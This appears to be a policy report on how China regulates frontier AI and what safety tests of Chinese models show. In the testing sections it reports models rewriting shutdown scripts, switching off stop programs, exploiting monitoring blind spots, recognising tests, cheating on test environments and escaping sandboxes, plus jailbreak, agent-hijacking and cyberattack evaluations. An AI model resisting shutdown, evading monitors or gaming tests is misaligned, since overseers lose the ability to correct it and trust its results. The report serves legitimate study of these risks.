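If the company never launches Heron and uses it only to write code and do research, the Interim Measures do not apply, because they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Ethics review may still be required, and the general duties to secure networks, report serious incidents and pay for damage still apply. But none of these rules limits how capable Heron may become or how much of the company's research it may carry out. The exemption covers internal tests like the one during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the best-known AI accident of 2026.

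In the second case, a company publishes Heron's weights on a foreign website and runs no service in China. The Interim Measures probably do not apply to it, because they cover services to people in the mainland. A Chinese business that builds a public chatbot on the model becomes the provider and must file, while a business in Brazil need not. This exemption matters less for DeepSeek or Moonshot, because they also run chatbots in China. However, the filing covers the hosted service and provides little assurance about the copy that people download.

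Export law could apply to AI developers in future. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to their list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not API access. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

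The draft would not necessarily stop open releases. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". Chinese developers have published many models since 2020, when the existing list first restricted some AI technologies. The prohibited categories depend on a model's training data and users, not its capabilities. If Heron were excellent at designing pathogens but had been trained only on public data, the reported bans would not cover it.

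In the third case, Heron answers political questions perfectly and can also break into a power company's network. It would probably pass the filing tests, since TC260 set no pass mark for hacking ability. Malware is illegal content, so the company would still have to stop its chatbot from writing it. The Cybersecurity Law and the Criminal Law also forbid supplying programs made specifically for breaking into computers, but a general-purpose model is not obviously such a program. Rules in force since 2021 restrict what the company may do with undisclosed software flaws that Heron finds, including whether it may pass them to foreigners other than the software's maker. But no binding rule requires anyone to measure Heron's hacking ability before release or to withhold the model because of it.

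Officials may close this gap. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says they may grade open models by risk. A July 2026 article in Lawfare predicted that officials would eventually restrict the release of very capable models, because hackers would use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party. Such a restriction would still apply to dangerous models, even though its motive would be political.

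### What the authorities have punished

The CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It does not publish a comparable count of rejected applications, so outsiders cannot work out how often the process stops a model or why.

In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and taken action against more than 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included unfiled services, tools for faking faces and voices, and unlabelled content.

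Individual cases have concerned prohibited content and labelling. In 2024 a district internet office in Chongqing punished an AI writing website for producing prohibited content and suspended its writing function for 15 days. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, and they appealed. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance products that year over labelling: the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement largely to the labelling rules.

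Chinese regulators appear to have taken no public action over a frontier risk, such as a model's ability to hack, help with biological weapons or escape control. This is little evidence of leniency, because they could not easily fine a company for an ability that no binding rule limits. They may also have raised such dangers privately, since they often summon companies for talks without punishing them, and these talks may not become public.

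There is apparently no public total for fines either. The fines in the AI rules themselves would be trivial for a company of ByteDance's size, and the 10-million-yuan maximum is for extreme cases. The power to suspend a service matters much more. During a 15-day suspension, a large chatbot could lose users who would cost more to win back than any of these fines, and a start-up that has to wait months for its filing may run out of money.

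Geopolitechs writes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since the generative AI rules. The labelling and companion rules are exceptions, and both concern harm to people who see the content or use the service.

### Fault and the duty of care

Courts can act where regulators have no rule, because someone who is harmed can sue. The Supreme People's Court's opinion has 24 articles on how to decide such cases. The lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document, which guides judges in applying existing law and creates no new law.

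Chinese civil law has three standards of liability. Under ordinary fault, the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault, while presumed fault requires the defendant to prove that it wasn't. Under no-fault liability, the defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it did nothing wrong. The opinion applies ordinary fault to AI unless a statute provides otherwise. According to Yablonskaya, the standard is stricter when AI controls a physical machine such as a robot.

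To decide whether a company is at fault, judges should consider the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the potential risk, what the company did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. If the defendant is a user, judges look at how far that person could foresee and control the damage.

Suppose an agent running on Heron escapes from an internal test and destroys a hospital's records. The hospital could argue that the agent was highly autonomous, that the company's sandbox was weak and that other developers use stronger ones. The company would answer that nobody can yet build a perfect sandbox. Both arguments are consistent with the opinion, so the outcome would depend largely on the evidence, and the company holds most of it. Zhao writes that in copyright cases, courts may require a developer that denies infringement to produce records of its training data and operations.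 The hospital would need a judge willing to require an agent's logs in a similar way.

The opinion also covers chatbots that defame people or reveal private information. A provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it does not act promptly. *People's Court Daily*, the courts' newspaper, explains that a provider may not always be able to wait for a complaint. Under the Civil Code, an online service is jointly liable if it knows, or should know, that a user is harming someone and does nothing. The court's adjudication committee does not rule out applying this rule to AI companies, which it said cannot profit without also taking responsibility. If Heron's developer saw a customer preparing an attack and left the account open, the hospital could try to use this rule.

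Under the opinion, judges should consider how open and closed models differ in how they work, how far their risks spread and how well anyone can control them. This could help developers of open models, who cannot see or supervise what people do with downloaded weights on their own computers, but it could also hurt them, since a judge might ask why a company gave up control of a model it knew to be dangerous. That argument would be stronger against a company that had found the danger in its own tests, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to test for it.

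Earlier cases suggest that courts will be cautious. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case in January 2026, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), evidently describing the same case, reports that the court asked whether the provider had strictly reviewed illegal content, warned users about the tool's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy. Complying with the CAC's content rules therefore helps a company defend itself in court.

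*People's Court Daily* mentions another case, in which the court held a provider liable after its AI system invented a criminal accusation. But *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature in 2026 that judges had respected a "margin for error" in innovation. The opinion concentrates on fake faces and voices, invented facts, online harassment, unfair pricing and self-driving cars. The court's announcement quotes Xi on preventing loss of control, but no court is known to have decided a case about loss of control.

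### How the 2023 rules became softer

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text came out in July and was much easier for companies to comply with.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other bodies, including the state planning commission, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology |
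| Scope | Development and use of AI for public services | Public services only, with research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that data are truthful and accurate | Providers take effective steps to improve the data |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| After illegal output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Retrain, with no fixed deadline |
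| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fine of their own |

The draft's accuracy requirement was practically impossible to meet, since every language model sometimes invents facts. Its data requirements could have been even more damaging. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the draft would have required all sources of training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Chinese companies, which relied on foreign models and websites, would have lost months. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, quoted by Teng (2023), concluded that many of the strictest controls had given way to the promotion of innovation.

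It is harder to say how much the companies influenced these changes. The changes removed the duties that would have burdened them most, and the CAC had invited their comments, but it did not publish them. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but it issued the final text jointly with economic and scientific ministries whose job is to promote the industry. These ministries could have demanded the same changes on their own, or they could have passed on the companies' complaints.

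The final rules were still demanding. The Center for AI Safety judged them more comprehensive than any AI law the United States, Britain or the European Union had passed by then. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in *AISN #15*, expected them to be hard on small companies without censorship staff. Large companies already had such staff, so they could accept the rules more easily.

The companion rules changed similarly between draft and final text, with the authorities softening several requirements but strengthening the protection of children. Industry representatives also contributed to the Supreme People's Court's opinion, which also avoids the strictest available standard. Chinese developers therefore seem to have some influence over the details of binding rules, even though their leaders rarely ask for or oppose such rules in public.

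### The planned AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025. Some observers thought the project had stalled. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts, disagreed. AI Safety in China reports that she argued the government was moving towards a broader approach of updating many laws instead of rushing out a single new one. For example, rules for driver-assistance systems could go into the Road Traffic Safety Law.

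In May 2026 the State Council said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Zhang, 2026). Kanchwala reports that the law would build on the existing rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It could do little more than combine those rules into one statute with larger fines, but it could also add new duties, since the current five-year plan calls for rules that divide responsibility among developers, operators and users.

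By early December there was still no law, and apparently no official draft had been published. Several groups of scholars, including one at Nanjing University, have written model laws. These are proposals to the government, so a clause on frontier risk in one of them does not show that officials support it.

### Whether China already has the rules Americans want

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* says in its full headline that China already has such rules, and it describes the Chinese framework as extensive. The easiest way to judge this claim is to compare Chinese law with each request Amodei and Altman have made since September 2026.

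| Request | Nearest binding rule in China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests of dangerous abilities | Security assessment before a public launch | Pass marks for hacking, biology or loss of control |
| Notification of serious AI incidents | Reporting of serious cybersecurity incidents within hours | Models that deceive their testers or escape without serious damage |
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | The Biosecurity Law's ban on biological weapons | A duty on developers to test models for this use |
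| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | None | Any limit on internal research |

The claim is strongest on the state's power to intervene. A Chinese developer needs official acceptance before it can launch a public chatbot, while an American one can generally release a model without it. The CAC also has provincial offices, a procedure for examining models and a record of suspending services. American lawmakers who want a government body to check models before release would have to create much of this.

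But the CAC uses these powers mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. No Chinese rule, including the Interim Measures, requires developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, as California's SB 53 does. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that Chinese appeals for international cooperation would be more credible if China passed a binding rule at least as strong as SB 53.

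China could probably add such a rule faster than the United States could build a new regulator. TC260 could add a hacking test with a pass mark to the standard that companies already use for filing, and the CAC could refuse models that failed. Every developer of a public chatbot would then have to test its models. The rule would still not cover models that a company uses only internally, or weights that a developer publishes abroad without offering a service in China. To cover those, China would have to remove the research exemption that the CAC accepted in July 2023.

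## What tests and disclosure records show about practice

A company that files a chatbot with the CAC has to test it first, but the public does not see the results. Outsiders have to judge Chinese developers by the results companies publish, other organisations' tests and graded indices. Reports on this evidence often conflate whether a company tests its models, whether it publishes its results, and whether the models are safe.

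Whether a company tests a model, whether it publishes the results and whether the model is safe are separate questions. A company might test a model for months and publish nothing, or publish a report showing that the model is dangerous. A weak model may be harmless even if nobody has tested it.

| Evidence | Does the company test? | Does it publish? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of published results | Weak, because private tests leave no trace | Strong | None |
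| Filing with the CAC | Strong, but mainly for content | None | Weak for frontier risks |
| Outside test that the company pays for | Strong for that model | Strong if the results are public | Strong within the limits of the test |
| Government test | None | None, unless the testers also check the company's own reports | Strong within the limits of the test |
| Graded index | Partial | Strong | Partial |

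### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis released a count of safety results from nine developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched 31 of them (3.6%) to a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some safety information that SemiAnalysis could not tie to a particular model.

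These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a model. If a company releases a new model in six sizes, each in a basic version, a chat version and a compressed version for smaller computers, it has released 18 models. A thorough safety report on only the largest chat version would cover 5.6% of the company's models, or 100% if all 18 count as one model family. The nine companies averaged about 95 models each, so the total almost certainly includes many small variants.

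The 3.6% share could be much higher if only major models were counted. If each company had released two major models a year since the start of 2023, there would be about 67. If all 31 published results belonged to those models, the share with published results would be about 46%, but the share with results by launch would still be about 13%.

The absolute numbers are therefore more informative than the percentages. Nine results at or before launch average one per company over nearly six years, regardless of the number of variants. Timing matters most for open weights, because a worrying result that appears after launch comes too late for the copies people have already downloaded.

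The count is much weaker evidence on whether the companies test their models. SemiAnalysis could not see private tests, and some of the 813 models must have gone through the security assessment that Chinese law has required for most public chatbots since 2023. The count is also not a tally of broken promises, because many of the models came out before December 2024, when most of the nine companies signed the domestic pledge. That pledge calls for disclosure of a model's limits and risks rather than test scores.

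SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures cannot show whether American ones do better. American developers also release small variants, which a fair comparison would have to count in the same way.

### Tests without published results

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows that small variants do not explain the whole gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Z.ai published scores for coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) records that the company reported no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent, or safeguards against misuse.

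Z.ai may well have run such tests on GLM-5.2, since it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had tested versions of an earlier model retrained for dangerous tasks. If so, it has not published the results, and customers must take its word for what it found.

Chinese institutions sometimes keep results private too. CAICT, the research institute that drafted the domestic pledge, tests Chinese models with help from the industry alliance that published the pledge. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that these tests found high risks but that CAICT anonymised most of the results. One round in July 2025 covered 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models.

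Because the results are anonymous, a hospital choosing between two models cannot tell which did badly, and a company loses no customers by leaving a fault in place. Outsiders also cannot check whether a model that failed one year has improved by the next. But companies may refuse to take part without anonymity, and each one can still learn about its own faults.

More companies have begun to bring in outside testers. Stan reports that Tencent worked with the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI in November 2026 to test its Hy4 model before release, when a bad result could still delay the launch. SemiAnalysis's count ended in September, so it does not include this testing.

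DeepSeek published its first widely read safety results in September 2025, in a paper in the journal *Nature* on R1, the reasoning model that had made the company famous in January. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported better results when its own risk controls were running. The paper was unusual for a Chinese developer at the time, but it appeared eight months after the model became available for anyone to download, and DeepSeek has since replaced R1 several times.

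### Concordia's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed public evidence on a Chinese model's frontier risks is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published in late November 2026. The consultancy tested the August version of DeepSeek's flagship in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It ran the tests with and without additional guardrails, and compared the model with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

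In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help a user solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had considerable knowledge of chemistry but did not match the strongest models on hazardous compounds.

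Most of the changes in manipulation since April were improvements. The model's covert attempts to influence people had become easier to spot, and it avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more often, though still clearly less often than the other models. On loss of control, Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

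Concordia also observed the model rewriting shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off, in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A business that runs the downloaded weights without adding its own controls should expect a rate closer to 40%. Neither figure shows that the model could have escaped from a company's computers, because rewriting a script in a test takes far less skill than escaping and continuing to run elsewhere.

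The results under attack are more worrying for ordinary misuse. Concordia's adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps changing the prompt until one works, lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 compared with ordinary requests, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan mentions that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards "brittle" in high-risk areas.

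Weak safeguards against clever prompts matter less if a model can provide little that would help a terrorist. Concordia's results would apparently put V4 Pro 0813 in the lowest tier of the policy that DeepSeek published a week later, although Concordia warns that low capability does not necessarily mean low risk once people are using the model.

Concordia ran its tests only through an API, so the measured drop of 40 to 65 points does not include the effect of retraining the weights.

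### What it means that DeepSeek paid

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which may have given Concordia a reason to be lenient, but the terms reduce that concern. The two sides agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no part in designing or running the tests and no right to block the findings. The report includes results that a client would have preferred to leave out, such as the 40% figure.

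Concordia still faces subtler pressure because it sells consulting to AI companies and would presumably like to work for DeepSeek again. It also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red-line categories, so its tests may miss risks that the framework omits. Developers also choose whether to commission a test, and if only those that expect a respectable result do so, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is.

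A tester that takes no money from developers needs another source of funds, and may not get access to a model before release or to a version without filters. American companies also choose their outside testers and sometimes pay them, so the Future of Life Institute asked companies about financial ties to their evaluators in its 2026 survey.

The assessment also came late. *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (The AI Downside, 2026) reported on 10 September that from 14 September DeepSeek would redirect all V4 Pro API requests to a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, until V4.1 Pro, which had no release date, was ready. By the time Concordia published, most of DeepSeek's API customers had probably been using a different model for two months. The findings still matter to people who had downloaded V4 Pro, but they could not have influenced the decision to release it.

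Results for V4 Pro do not necessarily apply to its successors. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported on a Chinese safety group's tests of what it called DeepSeek's latest model. The model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring, and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. These findings resemble Concordia's, though it is unclear whether the two sets of tests were independent.

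### When the model recognises the test

A safety test is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. Concordia looked for it in its test records and found it often on some standard benchmarks, including the one for resistance to shutdown.

This makes the 40% figure hard to interpret. A model that treats a scenario as fictional might rewrite the shutdown script because nothing real is at stake, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Concordia therefore advises caution about these results, and reassuring results need the same caution.

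*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months in 2026. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. The findings came from a laboratory called Neo Research, which also observed evaluation awareness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

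Test recognition can especially distort comparisons between an old model and a new one. Concordia found V4 Pro 0813 much safer than the April version. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could a greater ability to recognise tests, and Concordia's warning applies to the benchmarks that bear most directly on loss of control. The finding that guardrails help is less affected by this problem because Concordia tested the same model with and without them.

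Concordia also saw the model look for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problems. It found few clear cases, but in September DeepSeek's engineers had described similar behavior in their agents. Such cheating can make a model look more capable than it is.

### What government testers found

Governments can test a Chinese model without its developer's cooperation once the weights are public. Their findings are therefore weak evidence of whether the developer does its own testing, but good evidence of what the model can do and which requests it refuses.

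CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows that the model's refusals depend heavily on how a request is framed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But when CAISI dropped the malicious framing and gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, it refused none of them. A company that tested its model only with openly malicious requests could honestly report a high refusal rate and miss this weakness.

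GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

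CAISI compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who downloaded it might, but tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. The comparison is a fair measure of what an attacker can obtain but a poor one of how hard each company has tried to prevent misuse, because Z.ai's hosted service may block requests that the unfiltered model answers. CAISI also did not test versions that users had altered to remove refusals, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

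The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

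The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation was easier than reality because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate route to the target. On a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

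The assessment came out before the planned date for the weights, so Moonshot could have used it to delay or change the release, but nothing suggests that it did. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

Later models have grown more capable. In October the security firm Irregular tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute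 reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

These results mostly measure ability, which defenders can use as well as attackers. The finding that safeguards did not stop GLM-5.2 or K3 from developing attacks is better evidence of their developers' practices, because the developers could have tried to change that.

CAISI, the American institute, has an interest in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules that restrict Chinese developers. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, considered security faults alongside censorship, cost and the risk to American national security. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and in April 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The political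 framing warrants some suspicion, but the GLM-5.2 report describes its methods in detail, includes results that favour Z.ai, and confirms two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. British and Japanese testers have reached compatible conclusions about hacking.

### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 allows a comparison with American companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Three of the areas roughly match the three questions.

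| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | C- |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |

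The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside review. All three companies failed, while the top three American companies received a C+. The grades for current harms were much closer. They were based largely on safety benchmarks, where Z.ai and Alibaba were just behind OpenAI and ahead of Meta and xAI. The institute noted that Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected.

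If these grades are right, the two Chinese developers are further behind in showing how they assess risk than in how their models behave in standard tests. However, the current-harms grade also covers privacy, watermarks, military work and the handling of past incidents, and its benchmarks do not test whether a model can break into a power company. A C- is therefore compatible with GLM-5.2's readiness to develop attacks.

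The F grades for risk assessment do not prove that the companies fail to test. The institute relies mostly on public documents and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Companies could fill the gaps by answering its survey. Z.ai answered and still failed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, nor did xAI or Mistral, so their grades largely measure disclosure.

The experts received background on Chinese regulation so that they would not mark companies down simply for working under a different system, but they were not persuaded that the regulation was enough. The institute wrote that the three companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment, and called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That judgement is fair for loss of control, which Chinese binding rules barely address,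 but less fair for content and labelling, where the law already requires a great deal.

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Z.ai had slipped from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. OpenAI and xAI also slipped. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so DeepSeek's F does not reflect the Concordia assessment or its December policy, both of which would presumably help its grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks.

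Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose, including facts about training data and computing power that have little to do with safety tests. Its 2025 edition, the first to include Alibaba and DeepSeek, gave companies an average score of about 40 out of 100. It found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed little about how they had built their models, even though all three had published the weights.

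## Foreign law, stock exchanges and other reasons to speak or stay silent

DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for frontier risks well before it published a policy on them in December 2026. The policy therefore shows a new willingness to discuss these risks in public more than a new awareness of them. MiniMax announced limits on its M4 model the same day, but probably for different reasons. MiniMax had just seen what M4 could do, while DeepSeek was writing rules for models it had yet to release, in language that closely resembles a European code.

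| Possible reason | When companies would speak | What they would say | Who would speak first | Fit with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their models became more dangerous | Soon after a jump in ability | Specific test results | The developer of the most capable model | Good for MiniMax, poor for the others |
| Beijing welcomed the subject | After a senior speech or document | Official terms | Companies close to the state | Good on timing, poor on wording and order |
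| Foreign regulators or customers required it | Around August 2026, when EU enforcement began | The terms of EU law | Companies with the most foreign business | Good on DeepSeek's wording, weak on timing |
| They wanted to answer American critics | After the House report of 20 November | A defence of open weights | Companies the critics had named | Partial |
| They wanted to charge for their best models | When a model was good enough to sell | Broad discretion to withhold weights | Start-ups that need revenue | Possible, but too early to test |

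### More dangerous models

MiniMax named specific findings, such as M4's ability to escape its sandbox, and M4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model at the time. But danger alone is not enough to make a company speak, or others would have spoken sooner. In June 2026 the American think tank CNAS (2026) assessed models from seven Chinese developers and called the threats "concrete and, in several cases, immediate". Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in July, and Z.ai's models did well in hacking tests throughout the autumn. Neither company is known to have published a risk policy.

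DeepSeek's flagship, by contrast, trailed the best models in every area Concordia tested. A company can sensibly write rules before it has a dangerous model, and OpenAI's escaped agents had given every developer a reason to do so in July. Concern about danger may therefore have influenced DeepSeek too, but it does not explain why DeepSeek published a policy before Moonshot or Z.ai.

### Permission from Beijing

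Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in July, TC260 issued its new framework in September, and *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in November. By December a company could discuss these dangers without seeming to contradict the leadership. State media soon approved of the two announcements. Five days after them, Ma quoted a Beijing professor who praised Chinese companies' "transparency and responsibility" and said that stricter release rules were "not an abandonment of open sourcing".

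The wording suggests that DeepSeek was not simply following instructions, because it did not adopt TC260's three classes of risk or its method of grading them. DeepSeek knows how officials write about AI. A Chinese safety standard for generative AI lists it as one of the drafting organisations, along with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Baidu, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

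Official approval explains why publication had become safe better than it explains why these two companies went first. Alibaba and Tencent work with the government in many more areas, but there are only vague reports of new restrictions at either.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Publishing weights for download can count as placing a model on the market. Developers' basic duties are to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

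Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its equipment from attackers.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

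6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold. A model of the same design would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach it. An efficient developer can therefore build a strong model without automatically taking on the extra duties, although the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It is unclear which newer Chinese models exceed the threshold.

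Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. They would probably also lose the exemption if their licence made large commercial users negotiate separately.

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

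On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The recipients' names are not public, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek was among them. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the only companies known to have faced Commission questions about safety incidents were OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. A month earlier the Commission had faced criticism for enforcing the Act slowly and with too few resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

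No Chinese developer signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI when it opened in August 2025, and none appears to have joined since. By August 2026, about 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them, according to Zhang Ying's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Zhang argues that Chinese developers are caught between the cost of European compliance and Chinese limits on exporting the weights of frontier models.

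### How closely DeepSeek follows the European wording

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term. According to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026), DeepSeek writes that people usually call such dangers "systemic risks" or "frontier risks", and chooses the first. The policy most closely resembles the code's chapter on safety and security.

| Subject | EU code | DeepSeek's policy, as reported |
|---|---|---|
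| Dangers that need assessment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Chemical and biological; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| What makes a model dangerous | Capabilities, propensities, and the tools and setting available to it | Capabilities, propensities, resources and setting |
| Comparison with another model | Can reduce the developer's duties if the other model's risks are acceptable | Sets the tier, whether or not the other model is safe |
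| Outside evaluation | Normally required | Optional |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | No reported duty |

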